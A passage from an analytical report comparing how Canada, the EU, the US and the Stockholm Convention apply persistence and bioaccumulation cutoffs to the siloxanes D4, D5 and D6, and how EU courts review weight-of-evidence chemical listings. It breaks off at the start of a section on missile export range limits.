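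The same reform created classes for persistent, mobile and toxic substances and for very persistent, very mobile ones. These classes address the drinking-water chemicals that worried McLachlan. The criterion for mobility is log Koc, which measures how strongly a chemical binds to organic matter in soil. A chemical counts as mobile if its log Koc is below 3 and as very mobile if it is below 2.

The perfluorinated acid PFHpA illustrates the effect of adding a mobility criterion. Its log Koc is about 1.7 and it has been found in groundwater and drinking water, but studies in fish and aquatic food webs found little bioaccumulation. When the EU put it on the Candidate List in 2023, ECHA had to show bioaccumulation using data from pigs and from people, in whom its half-life can reach 3.3 years, and argue separately that its mobility was of equivalent concern. A supplier can now classify such a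 chemical on persistence and mobility alone.

In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the EU promised to bring the mobile classes into REACH as well. REACH Online's *Annex XIII*, an unofficial copy of the current text, still opens with the 2011 wording and covers only PBT and vPvB substances.

The mobile classes reuse the half-life thresholds from REACH. Hughes and colleagues had warned that these might not suit other purposes, since regulators developed them alongside criteria for bioaccumulation. A chemical with a half-life in fresh water of just over 40 days counts as persistent, yet less than 1% of it would remain a year after emissions stopped. PFHpA would last far longer, but both meet the same threshold. On the other hand, chemicals can break down much more slowly in cold groundwater than in a river, and Annex XIII has no half-life threshold for groundwater.

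## One group of chemicals under four sets of criteria: the siloxanes

D4, D5 and D6 are volatile liquids whose molecules are rings of four, five or six silicon-oxygen units. Manufacturers use them mostly to make silicone polymers for sealants, car parts, electronics and medical devices, and add smaller amounts directly to cosmetics and cleaning products, from which they evaporate. Canada, the European Union and the United States have each assessed at least one of the three, largely from the same laboratory studies, and have reached different conclusions. Comparing these assessments is therefore a way to find out how much of such a disagreement comes from the cutoffs and how much from the people applying them.

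### The cutoffs side by side

| | Stockholm, Annex D | REACH, PBT | REACH, vPvB | Canada | US, new chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Above 2 months | Above 40 days (fresh) or 60 days (marine) | Above 60 days | 182 days or more | Above 2 months; above 6 for stricter action |
| Half-life in sediment | Above 6 months | Above 120 days (fresh) or 180 days (marine) | Above 180 days | 365 days or more | Same as for water |
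| Half-life in soil | Above 6 months | Above 120 days | Above 180 days | 182 days or more | Same as for water |
| Half-life in air | Above 2 days, for long-range transport only | None | None | 2 days or more | None |
| Bioaccumulation | BCF or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000; without either, log Kow above 5 | BCF above 2,000 | BCF above 5,000 | Bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 or more; failing that, the same BCF; failing that, log Kow of 5 or more | BCF or bioaccumulation factor of 1,000 or more; 5,000 for stricter action |
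| What a pass leads to | A risk profile | The Candidate List, if the chemical is also toxic | The Candidate List | A screening assessment, if the chemical is also toxic | An order for controls or tests; a ban until tested |

The Canadian figures come from the *Persistence and Bioaccumulation Regulations* (2000), and the American ones from a policy statement that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in November 1999. Under the Canadian regulations, a chemical with a half-life of two days in air counts as persistent even if it breaks down within a week in every other medium.

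Some of the differences follow from the purpose of each test. The EPA's policy applies to chemicals that are not yet on the market, when a company has few customers to lose and the agency can ask for tests at little cost, so the policy can set a low BCF cutoff of 1,000. It also has two sets of cutoffs, and chemicals that meet the higher set face a stronger measure. Canada needed to sort about 23,000 chemicals already in use. Its half-life cutoffs for water and sediment are long, but a toxic chemical needed to be only persistent or bioaccumulative, not both, to be examined further.

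Purpose does not fully explain the cutoffs. Canada requires three times the Stockholm half-life in water and twice the half-life in sediment, although it uses its cutoffs only to decide what to assess and the Stockholm treaty can ban a chemical worldwide. Governments agreed to the Stockholm figure for water as one half of a bargain, and they probably would not have arrived at it by reasoning from purpose alone. *PBT assessment using the revised annex XIII of REACH* (Moermond, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) compares REACH with other frameworks that apply in Europe and finds that they differ in their criteria, in how assessors weigh evidence, and in what happens to a chemical that meets the criteria.

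### D4 and D5 against the cutoffs

In a draft nomination of D4, D5 and D6 to the Stockholm Convention, the European Union collected the published measurements.

| Measure | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in fresh water at 12 °C | 16.7 days | 315 days |
| Half-life in seawater at 9 °C | 2.9 days | 64 days |
| Half-life in sediment at 24 °C | 242 to 365 days; 47 days in another sediment | 1,200 to 3,100 days |
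| Half-life in air | 12.7 to 16.9 days | 10.4 to 11 days |
| BCF in fathead minnow | 12,400 | 7,060 |
| BCF in carp | 3,000 to 4,000 | 12,049 to 12,617 |
| Log Kow | 6.49 | 8.02 |

(The half-lives in water measure only breakdown by reaction with clean water. Nobody has a reliable half-life in soil. At 32% humidity, half of the D4 in a dry tropical soil was gone in 58 minutes, while in a temperate soil at 100% humidity little or none broke down.)

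| Test | D4 persistent? | D4 bioaccumulative? | D5 persistent? | D5 bioaccumulative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | In sediment only | In minnow, not in carp | Yes | Yes |
| REACH, PBT | In sediment only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REACH, vPvB | In sediment only | In minnow, not in carp | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | In air; in sediment only at the top of the range | In minnow, not in carp | Yes | Yes |
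| US, lower set | In sediment only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US, higher set | In sediment only | In minnow, not in carp | Yes | Yes |

D5 meets every criterion on these figures. D4 is harder to classify because its results vary with the fish and sediment tested. In one sediment its half-life was 47 days, which converts to 123 days at 12 °C. That is over the EU's cutoff for a persistent chemical in freshwater sediment by only three days, a margin small enough to make the cutoff look arbitrary, and well short of the Stockholm and Canadian cutoffs. If D4's longer half-lives increase in the same proportion, they become 633 to 955 days, well over Canada's one-year cutoff.

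D4 and D5 differ more in toxicity than in persistence or bioaccumulation. D4 has no-effect concentrations of roughly 4 to 8 micrograms per litre in fish and water fleas, below the EU's limit of 10. Researchers have found no toxic effect of D5 on fish, water fleas or algae at concentrations up to the most that can dissolve in water, about 17 micrograms per litre.

### What Canada, the EU and the United States decided

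Environment Canada and Health Canada published assessments of all three siloxanes in 2008. They concluded that D4 and D5 could harm the environment and that D6 did not. The government proposed to add D4 and D5 to its list of toxic substances. The silicone industry objected to the D5 proposal, and the environment minister then appointed a Board of Review, a panel of outside scientists that Canada's chemicals law allows when someone contests a proposal.

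The Board held hearings and reported in October 2011 that D5 did not pose a danger to the environment. It accepted that D5 was persistent under the regulations, but found that the chemical did not build up from prey to predator and was not toxic up to the limit of its solubility. The Board had data that the assessors did not have in 2008. The government dropped the D5 proposal in 2012 and kept D4 on the list.

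So Canada cleared the siloxane that passes every numerical test and regulated the one with mixed results. This is consistent with Canadian law, under which a chemical is listed because it may cause harm at the levels that reach the environment. The persistence and bioaccumulation numbers are only part of the evidence for that.

The EU, applying different criteria, put all three on the Candidate List in June 2018. According to the manufacturer Evonik, D4 met the criteria for a PBT substance, and D5 and D6 met those for vPvB, a class that requires no evidence of toxicity. D5 and D6 also count as PBT if they contain more than 0.1% D4. Germany prepared the dossiers on D4 and D5, and the European Chemicals Agency prepared the one on D6. No test of D6's breakdown in water or sediment existed, so the assessors inferred its persistence from D4 and D5. Silicone producers challenged the listings in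 court.

Since 2020 the EU has also barred wash-off cosmetics that contain 0.1% or more of D4 or D5. ECHA proposed in 2019 to extend the limit to D6 and to other consumer and professional products, and the Commission adopted a version of that proposal in 2024.

The American cutoffs have had no direct effect on D4 or D5, because the policy covers only new chemicals and both were on the market long before 1999. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA has to find that it poses an unreasonable risk. In 2014 producers agreed with the agency to measure D4 around wastewater outlets, and in 2020 the agency accepted the industry's request for a full risk evaluation of D4. The draft evaluation, released in September 2025, provisionally found that D4 poses an unreasonable risk. Like Canada, the EPA based this finding on exposure and harm.

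### The case that D4 is a false positive

McLachlan argues that D4 meets each criterion in a different place, whereas the original POPs met all of them in remote waters. The table compares D4 with PCB 180, one of the PCBs on the original list, using values from the model study his Arctic figures come from.

| Half-life in the model | D4 | PCB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 10 days | 108 days |
| Water | 4 days | 6.3 years |
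| Sediment | 1 year | 19 years |
| Soil | 5 days | 114 years |

D4 is also far more volatile than PCB 180. At equilibrium, D4's concentration in air is 490 times its concentration in water, while PCB 180's is about 1/300 of its concentration in water. Most D4 therefore stays in the air until it breaks down, which is why the model predicted so little of it in the Arctic.

He makes three more points. The lowest concentration at which D4 harms aquatic life is about 10% of its solubility in water, and he doubts that a remote lake that receives D4 only from the air could reach it. D4 accumulates in fish but not in mammals. And when emissions stopped after 40 years in the model, the total amount of D4 in the global environment fell by a factor of about 300 within six months, a half-life of about three weeks. If persistent chemicals are regulated because people cannot undo the contamination, D4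 is less worrying than its half-life in sediment suggests.

McLachlan thinks the review committee could deal with this under the existing Annex D by giving more weight to the clauses on transfer to a receiving environment and on comparing toxicity with exposure. He is unlikely to be biased toward industry on siloxanes, since he testified for the Canadian government at the D5 hearings.

### The reply from the regulators

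The European Union accepts in its draft that models predict little deposition. In the models it cites, the transfer efficiency of D4 (the share of emissions that ends up on the surface of a distant region) ranges from 0.0000044% to 0.016%, compared with 2.2% for PCB-28, a lighter PCB that serves as the reference. D4 is therefore between 140 and 500,000 times less efficient than a known POP at reaching remote ground or water, and the width of that range is a reason for caution about any single model result.

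The draft then argues that all these figures are too low. Laboratory tests have shown that siloxanes stick to mineral dust, soot and sea salt, but the models leave this out, and the half-lives they use for water and soil are uncertain. Snow may also carry siloxanes down from the air, especially in the polar winter, when there is little sunlight to drive their breakdown.

In a 2021 study that the draft discusses, Xu and Vogel put radioactively labelled D4 and D5 into a chamber of snow and let the snow melt. About 93% of the D4 evaporated again, 7% broke down and 0.1% reached the meltwater, compared with 12% of the D5. Xu and Vogel concluded that snow was not a valid route of deposition. The EU officials took the same results as proof that deposition is possible, and argued that with such large volumes even a low percentage is "of potential concern for remote areas".

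The model behind McLachlan's Arctic figures, which assumed emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year, allows a rough check of that argument. If the world emitted 100,000 tonnes of D4 a year, the half-kilogram in the Arctic would become about 50 kg, still 4,000 times less than the amount of PCB 180 modelled there at 1,000 tonnes a year. Volume alone is therefore not enough to justify calling D4 a POP. The model would also have to be wrong about deposition by a factor in the thousands.

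The EU's position might be right, and the best evidence for it comes from field measurements. Researchers have found siloxanes in Arctic air, in marine sediment under nearly 2,000 metres of water, and in the livers of sculpin, a fish that stays in one area, from a Svalbard fjord with no settlement. In sediment from Norwegian Arctic waters, D4 reached 8.6 nanograms per gram, while PFOA and decaBDE, which are both listed, reached about 1.2. This comparison supports the EU's position fairly strongly, though it uses only the highest values, and sediment is the medium where D4 lasts longest.

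Other measurements are weaker. Longyearbyen, a Svalbard town of about 2,000 people, discharges wastewater into the next fjord that researchers sampled, and cruise ships visit in summer. One team reported all three siloxanes in Antarctic soil, plants and krill, but two groups of critics questioned the results' reliability. Background levels of D5 in the samples were high. The EU's risk assessment committee thought the study should not be overlooked.

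The draft has enough exposure and toxicity data for a rough version of the comparison McLachlan asks for. The lowest concentration of D4 that affected a sediment worm was 730 nanograms per gram. That is 85 times the Norwegian maximum but only 12 times the highest value from remote sediment, 61 nanograms per gram in the Pacific. Regulators usually divide a laboratory result by ten or more before they call a level safe, because other species may be more sensitive. On these figures, D4 does not look like an obvious danger to remote places, but the margin is too small to rule out harm.

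### Different numbers, different weighing, different questions

A simple way to find disagreements caused by the cutoffs is to apply each set to the same data. D4's BCF of 3,000 to 4,000 in carp exceeds the EU's cutoff for a bioaccumulative chemical but falls below the Stockholm and Canadian ones. D6 is a clearer example because its BCF of 1,160 in fathead minnow would meet only the EPA's lower set of cutoffs. But other studies of the same chemicals gave BCFs above 5,000, so an authority that used another's cutoffs would still have had grounds to reach its own conclusion. For D5, the figures in the table give the same result under every set of cutoffs.

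The disagreements about how to weigh the evidence concern two questions. One is whether D4 reaches the ground in remote places. McLachlan and the EU officials disagree on this partly because they differ about how sure one has to be. He asks whether harmful exposure is likely, while the officials repeatedly write that some route of transport "cannot be ruled out", a standard that nearly all volatile chemicals made in bulk would meet.

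The EU and the Canadian Board also weighed the food-web evidence differently. The EU concedes that concentrations of D4, D5 and D6 typically fall from prey to predator in many aquatic food webs. The Board treated that as a reason to clear D5, while the EU officials gave more weight to the high BCFs and to the exceptions. These include two Norwegian lakes, studied after the Board had reported, where D5 concentrations rose by a factor of about 2.9 with each step up the food web. In Lake Erie the factor was 1.2, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.9, so concentrations there could be falling or rising.

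There is an awkward contrast with PFOS here. With PFOS, regulators reasonably gave build-up in mammals more weight than a low BCF in fish. With D4 the pattern is reversed, if McLachlan is right about mammals, yet the fish data are enough for a pass. Annex D permits both results. But a test in which evidence of build-up always counts and evidence against it rarely does will produce false positives, and assessors could reduce them by deciding first which animals are relevant to the chemical. (The EU officials dispute the premise. They cite storage of D4 and D5 in the fat of rats, and siloxanes in breast milk from 11 of 49 Swedish women.)

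Canada and the EU reached different conclusions about D5 mostly because they asked different questions, not because of how they used numerical cutoffs or weighed evidence. Canada asked whether D5 endangers the environment, and the EU asked whether it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, so both could be right. A government that cites another's finding to support its own should therefore check what question the other was answering.

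New evidence could still lead Canada to reconsider its conclusion. The EU draft cites a study of stored bream that German scientists had collected from major rivers between 1995 and 2017. At one site on the Saar, D5 concentrations in the fish exceeded a Swedish safety level for predators from 2003 to 2017. That would be a local problem near wastewater, which matters much more for a national law than for a treaty about long-range transport.

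### The nomination and the Canadian criteria in late 2026

The EU has tried twice to nominate siloxanes under the Stockholm Convention. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016), reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission asked member states to let it nominate D4. It argued that D4 met the Annex D criteria and that measures within the EU could not give enough protection against a chemical that travels so far. The Commission wanted the nomination ready for the review committee's meeting that September. Governments were still confirming how they would vote in April 2017, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2017), and D4 never reached the committee.

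In June 2023 the Commission confirmed that it intended to nominate all three, according to the producers' association Silicones Europe. This time it was considering a listing in the less strict Annex B. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Final US Multi Association Letter to USG Regarding EU Silicones Proposal* (2023) urged Washington to act against the plan, although the United States has never ratified the convention and has no vote. Carmakers and their suppliers asked for an impact assessment first, in ACEA's *POP nomination of D4, D5, D6* (2024).

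The producers' main argument is that a small share of uses causes nearly all the releases. Silicones Europe puts polymer production at about 98% of the uses of D4, D5 and D6, and attributes 98% of releases to the other 2%, chiefly cosmetics that the EU already regulates. If these figures are right, those other uses release about 2,400 times as much per tonne as polymer production does. This is a good argument for exempting polymers but a poor one against restricting the cosmetics globally, because EU law does not cover cosmetics sold elsewhere.

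The Commission now appears to have dropped the plan. BASA's *Proposal to nominal D4, D5 & D6 as persistent organic pollutants (POPs)*, an undated notice from a British trade association for adhesives and sealants, reports that the Commission decided to close it, and mentions the decision alongside the treaty meetings of 2025. But the chemical industry's entry in Germany's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Geplante POP-Nominierung der DG Umwelt der Europäischen Kommissionen* (2025), still said in August 2026 that the Commission intended to nominate the siloxanes again. The industry first filed that entry in March 2025 and may not have updated it. The EU's nomination for the committee's September 2026 meeting was the flame retardant TBPH, as National Law Review reports, so the committee has still not had to decide whether D4 is a POP.

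Canada has not changed its half-life cutoffs either, although Parliament reformed the country's chemicals law in June 2023 and told the government to give priority to prohibiting the toxic substances that pose the highest risk. The regulations, in the text current to 21 June 2026, still use the half-lives that the Canada Gazette (2000) published.

Regulators have also begun to look at what siloxanes break down into, which is largely silanols. One of these, DMSD, dissolves in water and comes down with rain. McLachlan left breakdown products out of his assessment of D4, and according to the EU draft, silanols are expected to degrade further into carbon dioxide and silica. But Norway and Sweden have proposed that the EU classify DMSD as harmful to reproduction and as persistent and mobile, and the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Høring* (2026) invites comments by 4 December. If they are right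 about DMSD, the rapid disappearance of D4 from air and water is less reassuring, because it would leave behind a drinking water problem, which Annex D is poorly suited to assessing.

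## How EU courts review weight-of-evidence decisions

After ECHA put D4, D5 and D6 on the Candidate List in June 2018, the companies that make them asked the EU's courts to annul the decision. The General Court hears such cases first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Neither court has its own chemists, so the judges have had to work out how much of an expert judgment they can check.

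| Substance | Main case numbers | Basis of the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4, D5 and D6 | T-519/18, C-559/21 P | Cutoffs in Annex XIII, applied by weight of evidence | Upheld |
| Phenanthrene | T-177/19 | The same | Upheld |
| 4-tert-butylphenol | T-661/19 | Disruption of hormones in wildlife; no cutoff | Upheld |
| Melamine | T-163/23, T-167/23 | "Equivalent level of concern"; no cutoff | Upheld |
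| Coal tar pitch | C-691/15 P | A formula with a cutoff of 25% | Annulled |
| Titanium dioxide powder | C-71/23 P, C-82/23 P | Suspected carcinogen, mainly on one animal study | Annulled |

The courts struck down two decisions, both of which depended on a calculation, and upheld the two that used no cutoff. Six disputes are too few to establish a pattern, but they count against the common assumption that a decision based on a number is safer to defend in court.

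### Manifest error of assessment

The courts ask whether the authority made a "manifest error of assessment". *Global Silicones Council and Others v ECHA* (General Court of the European Union, 2021) explains this test in paragraphs 51 to 54. An authority assessing complex science has broad discretion, and judges may not replace its view of the science with their own. But the authority must be able to show that it actually used its discretion, which requires taking all the relevant factors into account. The judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether anything necessary is missing from it, and whether it can support the conclusion.

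According to paragraph 47 of *Global Silicones Council and Others v ECHA and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), a company that challenges an assessment must first give reasons to doubt that the assessment is plausible, and the authority must then answer them if necessary.

Suppose an authority listed Chemical Q, the invented substance from the start of this report, although a field trial had found no Q in soil after a year. A court would probably uphold the listing if the authority had explained in the file that it gave the trial little weight because the instruments could not detect low levels. But the court could annul the listing if the file never mentioned the trial, even if everyone on the committee had read it.

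### Whether a high BCF outranks other evidence

The siloxane producers based their main argument on the 2011 version of Annex XIII, which requires assessors to consider all results together "regardless of their individual conclusions". D4 and D5 had BCFs above the cutoff of 5,000, but most field studies of D4 found no build-up from prey to predator, and feeding tests gave biomagnification factors below 1. The producers said that no type of data ranks above another in a weight-of-evidence judgment. In their view, the General Court had turned a high BCF into a presumption that other data could overcome only by refuting it (paragraphs 26 to 32 of the appeal judgment).

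The General Court had relied on the text of the annex, which defines bioaccumulation by the BCF in aquatic species and calls for weight of evidence "in particular" where assessors cannot apply the criteria directly. Because assessors can compare a reliable BCF directly with the threshold of 5,000, the court had concluded that the legislature gave reliable BCF studies priority, or at the very least that ECHA's committee of member states could give them more weight without manifest error (paragraphs 68 to 71).

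On appeal, the Court of Justice agreed and described two steps (paragraphs 39 to 44). Assessors first use all the available information to decide whether the BCF studies are relevant and reliable. If they are, assessors give the BCF priority, because the annex links bioaccumulation directly to it.

This moves most of the weighing to the first step. Once assessors accept the BCF as reliable, the cutoff largely decides the rest of the assessment, which is closer to the 2006 annex than the 2011 wording suggests. The producers were right that the result resembles a presumption, but that does not make it a misreading. Annex XIII kept its numerical cutoffs in 2011, and they would mean little if a reliable BCF above 5,000 had no special weight.

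The same logic ought to apply to a low BCF. ECHA listed BCPS despite its low BCF in fish, and the maker of BCPS could cite the siloxane ruling to argue that a reliable BCF takes priority here too. ECHA's best answer would be that a fish BCF is not relevant to a chemical that builds up in birds and seals. Relevance is a question for the first step, and the judges in the siloxane case did not have to decide whether a fish BCF is relevant to such a chemical.

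The producers also complained that the General Court had reversed the burden of proof by observing that a chemical that does not biomagnify in one food chain may still do so in another, since no company can test every food chain. The Court of Justice replied that ECHA had positive evidence of bioaccumulation in the BCFs, so it had not simply left the producers to prove that there was none (paragraphs 46 and 47). That is legally correct, but in practice a company whose chemical has a high, reliable BCF has little prospect of clearing it with field data.

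The General Court accepted ECHA's explanation of how it handled the feeding tests. Fish in these tests live in clean water and take up the chemical only from food, whereas fish in a polluted lake take it up from both food and water. ECHA's committee added that other chemicals with feeding results below 1 had BCFs above the cutoffs. The court called this "plausible" and did not require the committee to show that those chemicals resembled siloxanes (paragraphs 76 and 77).

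### D4's two places, and other arguments that failed

The producers, like McLachlan, objected that D4 meets each criterion in a different place. ECHA had found that D4 persists in sediment and bioaccumulates from water, and the producers argued that a chemical should have to do both in the same medium. The General Court answered that only the persistence criterion names particular media, and that a chemical can move from sediment into water (paragraphs 107 to 110).

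The producers also cited modelling in which siloxane levels fell quickly once emissions stopped. ECHA had acknowledged the initial drop but noted that concentrations in sediment persisted, and the court held that the difficulty of reversing contamination is not a criterion in Annex XIII (paragraphs 121 and 122). It was also irrelevant whether siloxanes are often present in water, because that is a question of risk and the annex concerns hazard. The Court of Justice interpreted the annex's requirement for data from "relevant conditions" to mean that test methods must be suitable, but need not match how the chemical behaves in the environment (paragraphs 86 to 88).

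The courts held that most of McLachlan's points are not relevant to the question in Annex XIII. This does not show that he was wrong about the Arctic.

Several other complaints were about method:

- The American Chemistry Council, a trade association that joined the case, wanted ECHA to give each piece of evidence a stated weight. The General Court found no duty to assign numbers, and said that authorities may weigh evidence quantitatively or qualitatively (paragraphs 93 to 97). Scoring spreadsheets such as the one by Hughes and colleagues are therefore optional.
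- The producers offered a newer way of reading food-web data, which compares how strongly a chemical tends to escape from each animal. ECHA could reject it as insufficiently validated (paragraphs 81 to 83).
- They accused ECHA of "cut and paste" because it reused a committee opinion from 2015. The court allowed this, since the earlier opinion applied the same criteria and the committee had added newer studies (paragraphs 58 and 59).
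- They objected that D5 and D6 counted as toxic only because of traces of D4. The Court of Justice accepted that ECHA could rely on the impurity without assessing the toxicity of D5 and D6 themselves (paragraph 104).

A parallel case, T-226/18, challenged the EU's limit on D4 and D5 in wash-off cosmetics. The General Court dismissed both actions on 30 June 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals, C-559/21 P and C-558/21 P, on 9 November 2023.

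### Hazards without a number

The General Court dismissed challenges to ECHA's listings of phenanthrene and 4-tert-butylphenol. Phenanthrene, a hydrocarbon found in coal tar and oil products, raised the same kind of dispute as the siloxanes, because ECHA had listed it as very persistent and very bioaccumulative. The case of 4-tert-butylphenol, an ingredient of resins, was different because ECHA had listed it as an endocrine disruptor, a chemical that interferes with hormones, and REACH has no cutoff for endocrine disruption.

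Article 57(f) of REACH allows ECHA to list a chemical that meets none of the standard definitions if it probably has serious effects and gives rise to an "equivalent level of concern". ECHA used this clause in December 2022 to list melamine, which manufacturers use in laminates and wood panels. Melamine persists in the environment, moves easily with water and can harm the urinary tract, so ECHA was mainly concerned about drinking water. Shortly afterwards, the EU added numerical criteria for mobile chemicals to its classification law.

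In *Case T-167/23* (2025), two producers challenged ECHA before the General Court of the European Union. One of their arguments was that ECHA had given inadequate reasons, because it had neither established that the effects were probable nor checked that the concern was equivalent. The judges treated this as a disagreement with the reasons ECHA gave. An authority meets its duty to state reasons if the company can understand the decision well enough to contest it and the court can review it, and ECHA's supporting document made both possible (paragraphs 17 to 22).

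The producers also challenged the vote. REACH requires unanimous agreement in the committee of member states, and the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary and Austria had abstained. Austria had stated in writing that it did not think melamine suitable for the list of substances that need authorisation. The court held that an abstention does not count as opposition, and that the committee could apply the rule that EU ministers use, under which abstentions do not prevent unanimity (paragraphs 38 to 54). A decision can thus be legally unanimous even when several governments decline to support it. This makes unanimity less reassuring for a test with no number, where agreement among experts is much of the evidence that the result is sound.

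The wood-panel maker Fritz Egger and others brought the companion case, T-163/23. According to the law firm reuschlaw's *ECHA prevails*, companies complained that ECHA had used new information after the public consultation closed, without letting them comment. The General Court dismissed both actions on 9 July 2025, leaving the listing in place (Court of Justice of the European Union press release, *The decision of the European Chemicals Agency identifying melamine as a substance*, 2025). reuschlaw describes ECHA's assessment as scientifically sound, but under this test the court can find only that it contained no manifest error.

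### A formula that gave 14,521%

Coal tar pitch is the residue left after distilling coal tar. In 2013 the European Commission classified it as very toxic to aquatic life, using a formula that EU law lays down for mixtures. For each constituent already classed as very toxic, the assessor multiplies its share of the mixture by a factor M, which rises tenfold as toxicity rises tenfold, and adds up the results:

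Sum of (share × M) ≥ 25%

A mixture with 0.5% of a constituent whose M is 100 scores 50% and goes into the most toxic class. Pitch scored 14,521%, or 581 times the cutoff, because of 16 constituents that make up 9.2% of it.

But the formula assumes that the constituents of pitch dissolve completely, while the background document for ECHA's own risk committee put pitch's maximum solubility at 0.0014%, about 71,000 times lower. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017), the judges compared that ratio with the factor of 581 by which pitch exceeded the cutoff (paragraphs 51 to 53). The error in the assumption was therefore large enough to change the result.

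Multiplying 14,521% by 0.0014% to estimate that effect gives a score of about 0.2%. A more cautious estimate is about 2.2%, which assumes that the dissolved part of the pitch consists entirely of the 16 toxic constituents in their usual proportions. Both scores are far below 25%. The court made neither calculation and did not find that pitch is harmless to fish.

The Commission argued that the formula left it no discretion, and Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands supported its appeal. The Court of Justice disagreed (paragraphs 39 to 47). The law does not forbid considering other factors, and its text refers to "all available data" and provides for using the method "where appropriate". The EU had copied the formula from a United Nations system whose guidance warns that rigid criteria work badly for complex substances. Applying the formula mechanically could also understate the toxicity of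 a substance with few known constituents. The Commission therefore had a duty to examine other relevant factors "carefully and impartially", and neither it nor ECHA could show that anyone had considered the solubility.

The ruling turns the formula's result into something like a presumption. Sunstein would expect officials to notice when a rule fits a case badly and to look for a way around it. But here the officials insisted on the rule, and the court had to add the exception.

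Low solubility defeated the pitch classification, but the siloxane producers failed when they argued that siloxanes are scarce in water. One reason for the difference is that solubility is a property of the substance itself, and the formula used for pitch had assumed a badly wrong value for it. The other is that ECHA discussed the unfavourable evidence in its siloxane files, while the pitch file contained no such discussion.

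The General Court annulled the classification in October 2015, but it still took effect in April 2016 while the appeal was pending, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice refused to suspend it. The classification applied for almost 20 months. A company that wants compensation must also prove a "sufficiently serious breach" of its rights. This was the issue in the General Court of the European Union's *Case T-645/18* (2020), which one of the pitch producers brought.

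### The density of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016, France proposed classifying it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's risk committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and in 2019 the Commission adopted that category for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are 10 micrometres or smaller.

The case rested heavily on one study of rats that had developed lung tumours. If the rats had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it, the tumours might be weak evidence about titanium dioxide in particular. The committee therefore calculated how full of dust their lungs had been, using the density of individual particles, and concluded that the overload was acceptable.

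However, very small particles clump together, and the gaps in the clumps lower their density. In an invented example, 8 milligrams of particles with a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre take up 2 cubic millimetres. If clumping halves the density, they take up 4 cubic millimetres. If clearance fails at 3 cubic millimetres, a reviewer would accept the study using the first volume but reject it using the second.

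The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found that accepting the study as reliable was a manifest error. It also held that the law covers only substances with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022). France and the Commission appealed.

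According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the Court found on 1 August 2025 that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, which is a scientific question. It still upheld the annulment because the committee had not examined how clumping might affect the calculation, and so had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study.

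The Court of Justice accepted that a single study can be decisive within a weight-of-evidence assessment, which should reassure regulators who have little evidence on a chemical, as with BTBPE. The Court left open whether the hazard was an "intrinsic property" of the substance. The General Court had reasoned that the tumours came from the quantity of dust in the lungs and not from the substance. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, thought that the law also covers hazards that arise from a substance's particular form.

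### Whether the review is too lenient

The siloxane producers thought the General Court had done little real review. It accepted explanations because they were plausible, and on appeal the Court of Justice would not reopen the facts. An authority that mentions every study that counts against its conclusion and gives some reason for discounting it will usually win. If so, judicial review could mainly lead authorities to document their decisions at greater length.

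France and the Commission complained that judges were doing the experts' work in the titanium dioxide case, and three governments backed the Commission in the case on pitch. In both cases, the courts overturned a classification that an expert committee had recommended and the Commission had adopted, because the assessment had left out one physical property. This is strict review, and an authority cannot use the complexity of the science to excuse such a gap.

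The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux argues that the titanium dioxide ruling relies on conceptual distinctions that show the Court of Justice is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. The criticism is partly persuasive, because a judge who faults a committee for ignoring clumping must already hold the elementary scientific view that clumping matters. Still, a judge can see that clumping could matter much more easily than choose the right density, and the distinction keeps courts from attempting the second task.

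EU courts are strict about omissions, but experts do not have to convince the judges that they gave the evidence the right weight. A listing based on judgment is likely to survive review if the file shows that the experts addressed each piece of contrary evidence, tied their reasons to the wording of the legal test, and checked the assumptions in any formula they used.

A court would seldom catch the kind of mistake that Bunke and colleagues found in how conflicting results were handled, if the file mentioned the results on both sides. Companies brought every case in the table. When regulators wrongly clear a chemical, its manufacturer has no reason to sue, so judicial review corrects false positives much more often than false negatives.

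### No court for the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention has no comparable court. Its article on disputes covers disagreements between governments, which can use negotiation, conciliation or, if both have accepted it in advance, arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A manufacturer cannot ask anyone to annul a listing. It can lobby its government to oppose the listing or refuse to be bound by it, and it may be able to challenge the national or EU law that implements it.

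If an EU court had reviewed the PFOA file, it would have asked whether the review committee had examined the studies that found no biomagnification, as well as those it selected and relied on. The committee could probably have defended its choice and the listing would probably have survived, but the committee would have had to put its reason in writing.

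## Range and payload limits for missiles: the export regime and Iraq

For most missiles, a range limit is easier to apply than a persistence criterion, because a good radar can measure how far a missile flies, while a chemical's half-life depends on the soil and the temperature. Governments have still argued for years about missiles close to two such limits, the 300 km line in a 1987 export arrangement and the 150 km limit that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1991.

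### 300 km and 500 kg

Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its 35 current members agree to apply common guidelines to a common list of items through their own export laws, but the regime is not a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's exports and the regime has no penalties of its own, although American law requires sanctions against some sellers.

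The list is an annex with two categories.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rockets and drones | Can deliver at least 500 kg to at least 300 km | Other systems with a range of at least 300 km, whatever the payload |
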